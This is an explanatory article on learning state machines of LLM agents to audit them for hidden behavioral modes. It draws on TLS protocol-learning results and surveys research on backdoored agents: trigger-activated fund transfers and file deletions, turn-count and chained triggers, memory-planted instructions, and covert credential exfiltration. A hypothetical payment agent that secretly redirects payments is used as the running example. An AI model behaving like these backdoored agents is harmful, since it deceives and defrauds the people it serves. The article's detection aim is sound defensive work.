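# Learning state machines of AI agents to expose hidden behavioral modes

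## How a state machine is learned by asking questions

Active model learning, or active automata learning, works out how a system behaves without reading its code. A program called the learner sends the system chosen sequences of inputs, records the replies and uses them to build a state machine, which is a diagram of the conditions the system can be in and what each input does in each condition. E. F. Moore posed the problem in 1956 and proved that in general it takes an exponential amount of work. In *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) split the work into two kinds of question and gave an algorithm that needs only a polynomial number of them. Today's learners still use both kinds.

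Security researchers have since applied the method to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, and have repeatedly uncovered vulnerabilities (Maehren, Erinola and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Internet-Based State Learning of TLS State Machines*). AI agents built on large language models (LLMs) are a newer and less orderly target. They can have behavior that stays hidden until a trigger appears, and a method that finds unexpected states in network software is an obvious candidate for finding it.

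### States, inputs and outputs

For software, learners usually build a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of states, one of them the starting state, and two rules. Given the current state and an input, one rule fixes the output and the other fixes the next state. Vaandrager and Melse (2025), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, write the machine as (Q, q₀, δ, λ), where Q is the set of states, q₀ the starting state, δ the next-state rule and λ the output rule. The machine's only memory is its current state, so past inputs can affect later outputs only by changing which state the machine is in.

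Their example is a turnstile. It accepts two inputs, a coin and a push on the bar. Suppose that the bar locks again behind each person who goes through. Then four lines describe the machine completely:

| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | push | "locked" | Locked |
| Locked | coin | no response | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | push | "free" | Locked |
| Unlocked | coin | no response | Unlocked |

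The coin never produces a visible response, and its effect appears only in the gate's response to the next push. Someone who tried each input once, resetting the gate before each try, would find the bar locked and conclude that the gate never opens.

### The learning loop

A learner that can't see the table has only the two inputs and a reset, which is a reliable way to return the turnstile to its starting state. Its basic step is the output query, in which it resets the turnstile, sends a chosen sequence of inputs, and records every reply. (In Angluin's original setting the reply is yes or no, and the query is usually called a membership query.) After the learner tries a push and a coin separately, the replies are consistent with a single-state machine in which a push always gives "locked" and a coin gives no response. This machine is the learner's first hypothesis, the state machine it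 currently proposes.

In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether the hypothesis matches the target on every possible input sequence. If it doesn't, the learner receives a counterexample, a sequence on which the two give different outputs. For the turnstile, coin followed by push is a counterexample, because the hypothesis gives "locked" at the end and the real gate gives "free". The condition after a coin therefore cannot be the same as the condition at the start, so the learner adds a second state. It then sends more output queries to find out where each input leads from that state, which produces a new hypothesis, the table above. The next equivalence query finds no counterexample, and the loop stops. In *LearnLib*, Frohme, Howar and Steffen describe the process as alternating phases of exploration and verification. The loop takes a few lines of code in their open-source library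 of the same name.

How far anyone can trust the learned machine depends on the equivalence query. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean*, Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) programmed Angluin's L\* algorithm in a language that also checks proofs, and proved its properties for the yes-or-no version. If the target is a finite machine and every counterexample is genuine, the loop terminates, and the learned machine never has more states than the smallest correct one. For the learned machine to be correct, the equivalence query must also return "yes, they match" only when the machines do match. A false yes therefore leaves a machine with too few states. This matters in an audit because the missing states may be the ones the auditor was looking for.

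With a black box, nobody can guarantee that the hypothesis is correct, because that would require already having the model. Practitioners use conformance testing instead. They run a planned set of input sequences on the target and compare the replies with the hypothesis. Any mismatch is a counterexample, and if there is none, they accept the hypothesis. Vaandrager and Melse explain that no finite set of tests can prove the hypothesis correct without further assumptions, because if the longest test has N inputs, a target can agree with the hypothesis for N inputs and behave differently from then on. They have ordinary faults in mind, but behavior could also be hidden deliberately this way. Testers can regain a guarantee by assuming a limit on the target, such as a maximum number of states.

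The standard algorithms also require a target that is deterministic, carries no data values in its messages and has a reliable reset, according to *Incremental Fingerprinting in an Open World* (Kruger, Johnsen and colleagues, 2026). A turnstile meets all three requirements.

### The mapper

Real software accepts an endless variety of messages, unlike a turnstile, which has only two inputs. The learner therefore uses an alphabet, which consists of a short list of abstract symbols for inputs and another for outputs. A separate program called the mapper turns each input symbol into a real message and each real reply into an output symbol.

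de Ruiter and Poll, in *Protocol state fuzzing of TLS implementations*, had to write such a program for TLS. The learner chose a symbol such as ClientHello, the message that opens a connection, and the mapper built the actual packet. It also had to keep track of the encryption keys, since later messages in a TLS session depend on keys that the two sides agreed earlier. Silence needed a symbol too: when nothing arrived before a timeout, the mapper returned "Empty". De Ruiter and Poll call this program a test harness. "Mapper" is the safer name where agents are concerned, because there "harness" has a different meaning.

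For an agent, the mapper might turn the symbol "pay invoice" into an English request with a real invoice attached, then sort what the agent does into a few outcomes, such as paying the account on the invoice, paying another account, or refusing. This is convenient, but if the mapper discards a difference between two requests or two actions, the learned machine cannot contain it.

### Agents and hidden modes

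An LLM agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act over several steps. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness, which is the code that constructs the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls external tools and keeps track of state. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) defines the harness more broadly, as all the code, configuration and execution logic outside the model, including system prompts and tool descriptions. The broader definition is more useful for auditing because any of these parts can change what the agent does. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the harness and the model working together. The learner therefore has a different target when the same model is given a different set of tools.

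An agent's states are less obvious. Its next action depends on the conversation so far, what its tools have returned, and any files or notes the harness keeps between steps. Because this history accumulates, an agent strictly speaking hardly ever returns to an earlier state. We learn a small machine in the hope that most of the history makes no difference to behavior as the alphabet describes it, and that the machine's states will capture the few distinctions that matter.

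Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. It can look up the notes attached to a supplier's record, and when asked to pay, it normally uses the account printed on the invoice. But once a certain kind of note appears in its tool results, such as one that mentions a change of auditor, it sends every later payment to another account. The note is the trigger for a hidden mode, which is a state or group of states that the agent reaches only under some condition and in which it responds differently from normal. As a Mealy machine, the agent works like the turnstile, with the note as the coin and the payment request as the push, except that the push doesn't return it to its original state. The agent produces an ordinary summary when it reads the note, so the change isn't visible until the next payment.

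Triggers can also arrive by routes other than tool results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a trigger as a condition T(x, e, m, h) on the current conversational input x, the environment e (tool descriptions or retrieved documents, for example), the persistent memory m and the state of the harness h. The agent's actions follow a malicious pattern when T = 1 and a benign one when T = 0. An attacker wants the attack to succeed when T = 1, the agent to stay useful when T = 0, and as few accidental activations as possible. The conditional rule may be in the model's weights, or it may be in the memory, the documents or the harness while the weights stay as the developer released them. A black-box method can be applied without knowing where the rule is, because it uses only the agent's behavior.

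Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) built agents like this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to use tools normally except when a trigger was present. The triggers included a place name such as Reykjavik, an internet address in a particular range, and a formal, bureaucratic style of writing. When triggered, the model took actions such as transferring money, changing a password or deleting a file. Once installed, the backdoors fired in about 100% of the runs with the trigger and 0% of the runs without it, so a tester who never used the trigger would have seen a normal agent.

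A hidden mode can also arise without an attacker. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless dishes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, and the misbehavior went well beyond recipes. They were testing whether mixing in harmless data removes such problems, and found that it partly hid them instead. In a real training run, nobody would have chosen fishing as a trigger or known to test for it.

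A Mealy machine gives one fixed output for each state and input, so it is a poor fit for the 8.7% result, where the cue only changes the probability of the behavior. The backdoors of Huang and colleagues don't pose this problem, but in both experiments a single cue is enough to bring out the behavior. A method built around sequences should be most useful for the payment agent, whose note and payment may be many steps apart.

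### What an auditor would get from a state machine

Most audits of language models so far search for revealing prompts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with implanted behaviors, such as secret geopolitical loyalties, that the models do not reveal when asked directly. They gave an automated investigator various tools for uncovering these behaviors, and the most effective tools had other models generate diverse prompts for the target. This approach can work well, but it produces a collection of transcripts, and it is hard to say what they leave out.

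A learned machine predicts the reply to every sequence over its alphabet, including sequences that nobody ran. Kruger and colleagues show why sequences matter with a small example, in which simplified TLS servers accept three messages: hello, key exchange and data. Two of the servers answer a pair of hellos identically, with a hello and then an error, but their replies differ when the sequence is hello, key exchange, hello, hello. A tester who tried only single messages, or short exchanges that seemed sensible, could easily miss the difference.

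The other advantage is that the auditor doesn't need to know beforehand what the misbehavior looks like. De Ruiter and Poll treat every superfluous state or transition in a security protocol as a reason for closer inspection, and report that these are typically easy to spot by eye. If a payment agent should behave the same way whatever notes it has read, but the diagram has two states, the second state needs an explanation. This works less well for agents than for protocols, because a protocol has a written standard that indicates roughly how many states to expect, and few agents have anything similar. The alphabet also has to contain the trigger in some form, because a learner with no symbol for the note will never send it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that when triggers depend on the surrounding agent system and not on a single prompt, the possibilities multiply, which makes exhaustive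 black-box testing particularly difficult.

Active learning chooses its own input sequences, whereas passive learning builds a model from previously recorded runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) uses passive learning to extract compact state machines from agents' logs, and proposes safety auditing as one use. Passive learning needs no access to the running agent, but its model cannot contain a mode that the recorded runs never entered.

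Active learning can in principle search for such a mode, but it may not find every one. De Ruiter (2015), who helped apply it to TLS, included the line "Will not find carefully hidden backdoors" on a slide in *Protocol State Fuzzing of TLS Implementations*. This limitation may matter less for behavior that nobody carefully hid, such as the agent's fishing-trip behavior, because a mode that training leaves behind by accident has no particular reason to be hard to reach. It still applies to a backdoor that an attacker designed to survive testing. The question is whether an auditor can run this loop on an agent, with its random replies and endless possible inputs, well enough to find a mode that someone, or training, has hidden.

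## What the method found in network software and what it missed

The best evidence that a learned state machine can expose unintended behavior comes from TLS. In 2015 de Ruiter and Poll learned models of nine TLS implementations, some in several versions, and found new security flaws in three: GnuTLS, OpenSSL and the TLS library that comes with Java. They used an alphabet of eight messages to learn the server models. The learned machines had between 6 and 16 states. Most took less than an hour to learn, but the slowest took more than eight hours.

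### Extra paths through a handshake

A TLS connection opens with a handshake. The client sends a ClientHello, the server replies with its certificate, and the client sends a ClientKeyExchange, from which both sides derive encryption keys. The client then sends a ChangeCipherSpec, to signal that it will encrypt everything afterward, and a Finished message, which contains a keyed hash of the whole handshake so that the server can detect tampering. If the hash is correct, the two sides can exchange data. A correct server has one main path to data exchange, and everything off that path should end in an error. De Ruiter and Poll inspected each diagram by eye, first for additional paths to data exchange and then for states that had no reason to exist.

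GnuTLS 3.3.8 had 12 states, more than the handshake needs. Most of the extra states came from the heartbeat, a small message meant to keep an idle connection open. From every state in the handshake, a heartbeat led to a parallel state, where the handshake seemed to continue as usual until the server answered the Finished message with an internal error. De Ruiter and Poll called this the "shadow" path and found the cause of the error in the code. The server collected handshake messages in a buffer so that it could hash them at the end, and a heartbeat emptied the buffer. If an attacker could make both sides empty their buffers at the same moment, the final check would no longer protect the earlier messages, although the timing would be hard to get right. The developers fixed the bug, and the state machine for version 3.3.12 had 7 states and no shadow path.

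In the Java library, an extra path did reach data exchange. If the client left out the ChangeCipherSpec and sent an unencrypted Finished message, the server completed the handshake anyway. It then encrypted its own data but expected the client's data in plain text. Anyone on the network could read or alter what the client sent, while the applications at both ends treated the connection as secure. Oracle fixed this flaw, CVE-2014-6593, in January 2015. The learned machine had 9 states both before and after the fix. The difference was in where one transition led, so an auditor who only compared the number of states would have missed it.

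Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues found the Java flaw independently in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). They wrote a reference state machine by hand and tested libraries with sequences generated from it. Their tests also covered export cipher suites, deliberately weak encryption options left over from old US export rules, and exposed FREAK, a flaw that let attackers break into connections. De Ruiter and Poll's alphabet included heartbeat messages but no export suites, and they did not find FREAK. De Ruiter and Poll attribute part of the difference in results to this difference in coverage.

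An extra state can also be a false alarm. In the OpenSSL 1.0.1j model, a second ClientHello leads to states from which no handshake succeeds. The handshakes failed because OpenSSL restarted its record of the handshake at the second ClientHello and the researchers' test program, the mapper, did not, so their hashes no longer matched. An agent's mapper could easily produce false alarms of the same kind.

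### From nine programs to 1,304 servers

De Ruiter and Poll ran their targets in a laboratory, where they could adjust the setup until learning worked. Maehren and colleagues learned models of live servers over the internet, using final alphabets of 40 to 60 symbols. When a server contradicted an earlier reply, they repeated the query seven times and kept the most common answer. They started with 7,337 domains in bug bounty programs, which invite outsiders to look for flaws, and ended with 1,304 models.

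A "model" here is the last machine learned for one domain. The learner produced up to 13 machines for each server as the alphabet grew, but the total excludes the earlier ones. It includes 19 domains where learning stopped early. The 1,304 domains shared 835 IP addresses, and many domains probably ran the same software, so the study covered far fewer than 1,304 different implementations. Learning finished on 22% of the domains that supported TLS.

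The machines had 21 states on average and as many as 39, and there were too many of them to read by eye. Maehren and colleagues therefore wrote a program to flag extra paths:

1. It marks as an error state any state that no message leads out of, apart from opening a new connection.
2. Starting from the initial state, it follows rules based on the TLS standards about which message may come next, and marks every state and transition it reaches as permitted.
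3. It flags any other transition that does not end in an error state. A transition that leads from outside the permitted part back into it is especially suspicious, because a client could use it to complete a handshake that the standard forbids.

During learning, the system also ran the flagged sequences on the real server, since an extra path might exist only in a mistaken hypothesis. (The learner tested each hypothesis with 42,000 random sequences per state as well.) The analysis took about two seconds per machine. It also looked for odd error messages and for known cryptographic weaknesses, with these results:

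| What the program flagged | Domains, out of 1,304 |
|---|---|
| Server ignores a message it should not ignore | 465 |
| Suspicious error message | 282 |
| Server rejects a permitted message | 39 |
| Transition leaves the permitted part without an error | 33 |
| Forbidden path back into the permitted part | 2 |
| Padding oracle | 2 |

A padding oracle is a server that responds differently to a tampered message depending on whether the filler bytes at its end are valid. This difference can let an attacker decrypt data. The two servers sent an error message in one case and dropped the connection in the other.

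The other serious flaw affected 11 domains that appeared to run Citrix NetScaler. These servers accepted two ClientHello messages and used both to settle the connection's parameters, but left the first out of the hash that should cover the whole handshake. An attacker between the client and the server could insert their own ClientHello, and the final check would still succeed.

Most of what the program flagged was much less serious. For instance, 43 domains tolerated application data in the middle of the handshake. To find out whether this mattered, the researchers sent the first half of a web request during the handshake and the second half afterwards. No server answered the request, which suggests that the servers had discarded the first half, but without the servers' code the researchers couldn't be sure the behavior was harmless. Serious vulnerabilities turned up on about 1% of the domains.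 The share might be higher elsewhere, since companies with bug bounty programs have usually had their sites tested already.

The method also uncovered a complete authentication bypass in DTLS, a relative of TLS, according to *A2ABreak* (2026). *Finding SSH Strict Key Exchange Violations by State Learning* (2025) applies the method to SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines.

### Bugs that look like backdoors

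The TLS flaws look like accidents, although some of them would have served an attacker as well as a backdoor. Thomas and Francillon (2018), in *Backdoors*, define a backdoor as an intentional construct that compromises a system's expected security by giving access to privileged functions or information. It has four components:

- **Input source:** where the activating input comes from, such as a network connection.
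- **Trigger:** the condition that the input has to meet.
- **Payload:** the steps that take the system from the trigger to the attacker's goal.
- **Privileged state:** the condition in which the attacker has access that they should not have.

The Java flaw fits this description, except that it was unintentional. Its input source is the network connection, and its trigger is a Finished message without a ChangeCipherSpec before it. The payload is the transition that completes the handshake, and the privileged state is a connection on which the server accepts unencrypted data.

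Thomas and Francillon account for intent by comparing the state machine the developer had in mind, the one that actually exists and the one the user expects. An intentional backdoor is in the developer's machine and the actual machine, but not in the user's. An accidental vulnerability is only in the actual machine. Active learning approximates the actual machine, which an auditor can compare with what users expect. This can expose a hidden path, but it can't show whether anyone put it there on purpose, because active learning provides no information about what the developer had in mind.

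Thomas and Francillon suggest reading intent from the code where possible. If the program contains an explicit route from the trigger to the payload, such as a hard-coded password, they classify the backdoor as intentional. If the route depends on something that looks like a bug but other evidence points to intent, they call it a deniable backdoor, and concede that technical evidence alone cannot distinguish it from an accident. The rule is less convincing for the Java library, where the extra path was part of ordinary program logic but still looks like a forgotten check. The rule is even harder to apply to a language model, because its weights contain no readable equivalent of a password check. An auditor would have to look for intent elsewhere, such as in the training data or the record of who changed the agent's prompts.

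### Why planted backdoors are harder to find

There appears to be no published case of model learning exposing a deliberately planted backdoor in software in real use. De Ruiter and Poll wrote that their approach would not detect deliberate backdoors such as one triggered by sending a particular message 100 times.

Suppose that a server ignores the first 99 copies of a message and unlocks at the hundredth. It needs a different state for each number of copies received, but nearly all of these states give the same replies to any short test. The learner therefore represents them as a single state in which the message has no effect. De Ruiter and Poll checked their hypotheses with the W-method, a systematic way of generating tests, and allowed for two more states than the learner had found. With that setting, the search for counterexamples covered sequences of at most 18 messages, even for their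 largest machine. A tester who suspected this trigger could find it with a single query, but one who didn't would have to find it among more than 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of 100 messages over an eight-symbol alphabet.

McMahon Stone, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn*, come closest to testing the method on deliberate backdoors, because they planted some themselves. They first wrote a toy protocol in which 11 repeated opening messages bypass authentication. A black-box learner took about 360,000 queries and 20 hours to find the bypass, and had not finished after four days. They then added four lines to OpenSSL so that five unexpected messages would bypass the check on a client's certificate. The black-box learner, using an alphabet of 21 messages, had not found this backdoor after three days and about 100,000 queries.

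StateInspector, the tool McMahon Stone and colleagues built, found the OpenSSL backdoor in under two hours with about 1,200 queries. It reads the server's memory as well as its replies, so it can detect a change in a counter long before the counter affects any output. This is good evidence that auditors should look inside the target when they can, but it doesn't help with an agent they can only reach from outside. McMahon Stone and colleagues also point out that deep states occur by accident. One Wi-Fi router permitted a downgrade to a weaker cipher after three failed handshake attempts. A search that allowed for only two extra states would have missed this.

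Real backdoors tend to be triggered by a secret value. Thomas and Francillon break down eleven backdoors, and most work this way. One D-Link router, for example, skipped the login for any browser that identified itself with a particular string. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) collects seven authentic backdoors, each triggered by a secret value or command. One was in a file server that gave full control to anyone whose username contained ":)". A learner with a single symbol for "send a username" could try that symbol in every possible order and never find this backdoor, because the mapper would fill in the same ordinary name each time. This is probably a bigger reason than search depth for the lack of real cases.

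Kokkonis and colleagues searched for such values by fuzzing, or automatically generating large numbers of inputs. Their tool tracks which parts of the program each input reaches and compares the system calls that similar inputs produce. It found all seven authentic backdoors and ten artificial ones in an hour and a half on average, though 13% of the individual runs failed. They left out the backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool, because triggering it requires a message signed with the attacker's private key. No one without the key could find such a message by trying inputs in any reasonable time. Someone could put the same kind of check in an agent's harness, and no realistic number of queries would get past it.

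In *Text backdoor detection using an interpretable RNN abstract model*, Fan, Si and colleagues (2021) also relied on access to a neural network's internals. They built an automaton from the workings of a text classifier and used it to detect the words that activated a planted backdoor.

### What carries over to agents

A serious fault in TLS software can stay hidden because it appears only when messages come in an unusual order. Triggering the Java flaw required only leaving out an expected message, not sending a malformed or secret one, so a tester who kept to the normal sequence would never have encountered it. An agent's behavior can depend on order in the same way, and some evidence suggests that small state machines can capture useful parts of that behavior. The machines in *Automata from Agent Traces* could predict an agent's next step and warn of failures, but they cover only behavior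 that appeared in the logs.

Maehren and colleagues took their rules for permitted transitions from the TLS standards, but agents rarely come with anything similar. Even the TLS standards leave room for interpretation, and de Ruiter and Poll obtained a different state machine for every server implementation they tested. The protocols that connect agents to one another do have specifications. *A2ABreak* models one of these protocols, A2A, as a state machine to look for vulnerabilities against its specification. For the agent itself, an auditor could compare two versions, as de Ruiter and Poll did with GnuTLS, and ask for an explanation of every difference.

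TLS servers are also close to deterministic. One implementation, miTLS, seemed to reply at random in the laboratory because some replies arrived late, and a longer timeout solved the problem. A longer timeout would not make an LLM agent deterministic, because the agent can choose different actions when given exactly the same input.

TLS has a small set of message types, and de Ruiter and Poll could test all nine implementations with one mapper. Even with a fixed set of messages, the mapper's details can decide the result. McMahon Stone and colleagues found a vulnerability in a Linux Wi-Fi program that let an attacker replay the last message of the handshake. With a small alphabet, black-box learning found it only if the mapper reused the previous value of a counter in each message. If the mapper increased the counter, the learner needed a larger alphabet and then could not finish checking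 its model within eight hours. In a test of an agent, the mapper has to fix the wording of every request and the contents of every document and tool result that the agent reads.

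## Choose the triggers to cover and build the test interface

An auditor has to choose the alphabet, and with it the triggers to look for, before running any queries. Published attacks are a reasonable place to start, but researchers planted nearly all of these triggers themselves. The attacks therefore show which kinds of trigger are possible, but not how often each kind occurs in agents that people use.

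### Kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is something in the user's request. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tests models that react to an exact phrase, a topic or a tone, and one that reacts only when two conditions are both met. It treats censorship of politically sensitive topics as a related case, because a censored model also answers normally on other topics.

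A trigger can also be in the context that the harness supplies. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes SilentCall, an attack in which an agent works normally until the system date reaches a chosen year. The place names that Huang and colleagues used could also appear in the system prompt. Other triggers enter through tools. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives the example of an agent that changes its behavior when a directory contains a certain file. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) adds memory retrieval and the agent's own planning steps to the places where a trigger can enter.

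Other triggers depend on how the conversation has gone. *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to behave normally for eight turns and differently from the ninth, whatever the user says. A variant requires both the turn and a keyword. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the accumulated conversation. *Chain-of-Trigger* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses three cues in a fixed order. The later cues appear in what the environment returns, and the attack stops if any cue is missing or out of place. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026), the trigger is a word that the model itself used in an earlier reply. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that instructions saved in an agent's memory can also take effect in a later session.

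Training can create a trigger that nobody chose. After Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that included insecure code, all three coding-related contexts they tried made misaligned answers more common.

The table below is a calculation, not an experimental result. It assumes that the agent's normal behavior, when described with this alphabet, has a single state.

| Trigger | Input symbol that must exist | Extra states | Can the learner reach it? |
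|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase or topic in a request | A request that contains it | 0, or 1 if the change lasts | Yes, in one step |
| Date or location in the system prompt | A change to that field | 1 | Yes, if the auditor controls the field |
| Tool result or file | A tool result with that content | 1 | Yes, if the agent calls the tool |
| Ninth turn onward | Any user turn | 8 | Only in tests of at least nine turns |
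| Ninth turn onward, plus a keyword | A request with the keyword | 8 | Only if the keyword comes in the ninth turn or later |
| Length of the conversation | A very long message | 1, or more if short messages add up to the length | Yes, if the tests are long enough |
| Three cues in order | One for each cue | 2, or 3 if the change lasts | Only if a test has all three in order |
| Word in the agent's own reply | A request that tends to draw the word out | 1 | Sometimes, because the agent may not say it |
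| Saved instruction that acts in a later session | One that plants it, and one that starts a session without erasing memory | 2 | Only if memory survives between sessions |

The rows mix two problems that need different remedies. A content trigger depends on what a message contains, so the learner misses it at any test length unless some symbol produces that content. A sequence trigger can consist entirely of ordinary messages, and the learner misses it if no test is long enough. An auditor with a fixed budget has to choose between more symbols and longer tests. Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by placing the target turn deeper than auditors usually test.

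The number of extra states a trigger needs is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. The turn-number trigger needs eight, but every nine-turn conversation sets it off, so one test of that length would expose it. The three cues need only two or three extra states, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols, just one of the 125,000 possible three-symbol sequences is the right one.

Long messages can't replace many turns when testing the models that Lu and colleagues trained. In one of these models, the ninth turn activated the backdoor 97% to 99% of the time, whether the conversation contained about 1,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) or 3,900. The eighth turn almost never activated it, even with 3,800 tokens. However, one long message might be enough for the length trigger in *MetaBackdoor*.

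### In what sense an agent has states

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If nothing else carries over from one step to the next, the agent has a finite number of possible situations, because only so many texts fit in the window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^500,000 ways to fill it, so a learner that treated each one as a separate state would never finish.

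Memory outside the window can remove even this limit. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* that an agent's control program is finite-state only if everything it can store between steps has a fixed maximum size. If the agent can add to a file indefinitely, it isn't finite-state, no matter how short the messages are. An auditor can cap the file's size or the length of each test, but the learned machine then describes the agent only within those limits.

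Either way, the learner can recover only an abstraction, in which one state stands for a huge number of detailed situations. ATLAS and AgentEval, which build models from agents' runs, also depend on abstraction. The hard part is deciding which situations to group together. Koohestani and colleagues call an abstraction exact for control if any two situations in the same abstract state allow the same abstract moves. They prove that if an agent has bounded memory and the abstraction is exact, a finite automaton generates exactly the possible sequences of inputs and actions.

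The proof of this result assumes that the model might make any move the harness permits, so the result doesn't account for which moves the model tends to make. The payment agent's harness lets it pay any account, both before and after it reads the note about a change of auditor. An abstraction could therefore be exact in this sense and still merge the two situations into one state, and the state machine would not show the hidden mode. An audit needs a stricter rule, under which two situations share a state only if the agent would behave the same way from then on. Nobody can check this for every situation, so choosing the symbols always involves some guesswork.

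### What a reset has to clear

Opening a new chat is not enough to return an agent to its starting state. A true reset restores all of the following:

- the conversation, including any summary that the harness has made of it
- long-term memory, along with saved notes and skills
- files, and records in any service that the agent can change, such as a test bank account
- the clock, which should show the same date and time at the start of every run

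*Plant, Persist, Trigger* reports one set of attacks on an agent that used the model Qwen3.5-Plus. Of the instructions that reached the agent's memory, 41% took effect in the same session, and the total rose to about 86% after a new session started. If an auditor's reset left such an instruction in memory, it would carry over into later queries. The same input sequence would then produce different replies depending on what the learner had sent earlier, and the auditor might mistake this for randomness in the model.

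Yet if the auditor wipes the memory between conversations, no test can reveal a trigger that works across sessions. The auditor can instead make "new session" an ordinary input symbol that closes the conversation but keeps the memory, and use the full reset only between queries. Maehren and colleagues did something similar for TLS with a symbol that reset the network connection. Once a client had completed a handshake, this symbol did not return it to its starting state, because the client could now resume its earlier session. Most of the harmless states then appeared twice, once with a session to resume and once without. An auditor should expect similar duplication in an agent with memory.

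The auditor should also freeze the date and let only an input symbol change it. Otherwise, an agent with a date trigger could change its behavior partway through an audit that runs past New Year.

The auditor can check the reset with few extra queries by running a fixed sequence several times at the start of the audit and again after thousands of other queries. If the replies have shifted, some state has probably carried over despite the reset. If another company hosts the agent and the auditor cannot reach its memory, a new account for each query may be the closest substitute, though it does not reset the clock.

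### Input symbols

A first input alphabet for the payment agent could be quite small:

| Symbol | What the mapper does |
|---|---|
| pay | Asks the agent to pay an invoice |
| look up | Asks about a supplier, and makes the simulated database return a note |
| next year | Moves the date in the system prompt forward by a year |
| new session | Closes the conversation and keeps the memory |

"Pay" is a user turn, so the mapper can send it directly. "Look up" is harder because the agent decides when to call a tool. The mapper has to word the request so that the agent consults the database, and the simulated database has to return the chosen note. If the agent replies without consulting the database, the mapper should report this as a separate output. Otherwise, a note the agent never read will appear in the learned machine as a note that has no effect.

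Some symbols make no sense at certain points, such as a request to resume a TLS session before one exists. The mapper that Maehren and colleagues used returned a special "illegal" reply to these requests without contacting the server, and did the same for every later symbol until the next reset. This avoids many pointless connections but leaves the server's actual response unknown. When testing an agent, it is safer to use this shortcut only for impossible steps and to send those that merely seem pointless.

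An odd message may be the one that exposes a hidden mode. Maehren and colleagues included messages that only a server should send, because a 2018 flaw in SSH software had let attackers skip authentication by sending one of these to the server. For an agent, the equivalent would be a tool result it never requested, or a user message made to look like a tool result.

The mapper should also use the agent's normal chat format. Chat software wraps each message in markers that identify the speaker and separate the turns, and the models that Lu and colleagues trained relied on these markers. When they put conversations in another format, with the same words in the same order, the backdoor fired only 4.6% of the time. A mapper that pasted a whole conversation into one message could therefore miss the trigger even if the conversation had nine turns.

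### Output symbols

Tool calls are a better basis for output symbols than the agent's wording because they have a fixed format and are how the agent affects anything outside the conversation. An agent can word the same answer in many ways, so if each wording were a separate output, almost every run would look like new behavior. For the payment agent, the outputs might be "paid the account on the invoice", "paid another account", "looked up a supplier", "no tool call" and "anything else". Without "anything else", the mapper would have to put an unexpected action into one of the expected categories.

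The mapper should record every tool call in a turn, since an agent can make the expected call and others as well. In SilentCall, the triggered agent makes the legitimate call and a second one that sends out login credentials. *Model-as-a-Trojan* reports that this happens on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and that the visible reply never mentions it. A mapper that checked only for the expected call, or only the text, would record this behavior as normal.

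Some hidden modes don't involve tools. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues trained models to answer in a single sentence from the ninth turn onward. The answers were still relevant, but GPT-4 rated them about two to three points lower on a ten-point scale than the original models' answers. An output alphabet based only on tool calls would miss this change, but a symbol for unusually short replies would catch it. In addition to messages, Maehren and colleagues' output symbols included the number of records a server sent and the state of the underlying connection, because earlier studies had found flaws visible only there.

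Each additional output makes it more likely that harmless variation will look like a new state, so it makes sense to begin with tool calls and their most important arguments, save the full transcript of every run, and add other outputs later if the transcripts show a need for them.

### One symbol for many messages

"Look up" stands for every note the database could return. The mapper has to choose an actual note each time, a step called concretization, and it can miss the notes that fire the trigger. If a fraction p of the notes fire the trigger and the mapper picks n notes at random, the chance that none of them fires it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if one note in 1,000 fires it, the chance that 100 picks all miss is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

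| Messages that fire the trigger | Chance that 100 samples all miss | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | about 30,000 |

One in 1,000 is a realistic figure for an ordinary word. In three large collections of chatbot conversations, Zhang and colleagues found "penguin" in 0.6 to 1 of every 1,000 exchanges and "axolotl" in 2 to 5 of every 100,000. Attackers have reason to prefer rare words because a common one would set off the backdoor by accident.

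The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the mapper draws a new note each time. A mapper that always sends the same note has taken only one sample, however many queries it runs. A note that fires the trigger also has no visible effect until the agent makes a payment, so a query that ends at the note would miss the trigger. Even when a payment follows, one strange result among hundreds of normal ones looks like random noise, and a majority vote over repeated runs with fresh notes would discard it. The mapper should therefore save the exact text behind every symbol, so that the auditor can rerun a strange result with the same note.

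Accidental triggers may be easier to hit than an exact password, which similar text does not set off. The effect that Dubiński and colleagues found appeared with a web application template, a general code template and, more weakly, a note about a Python programmer. A single symbol for "coding context" would probably have been enough to find it.

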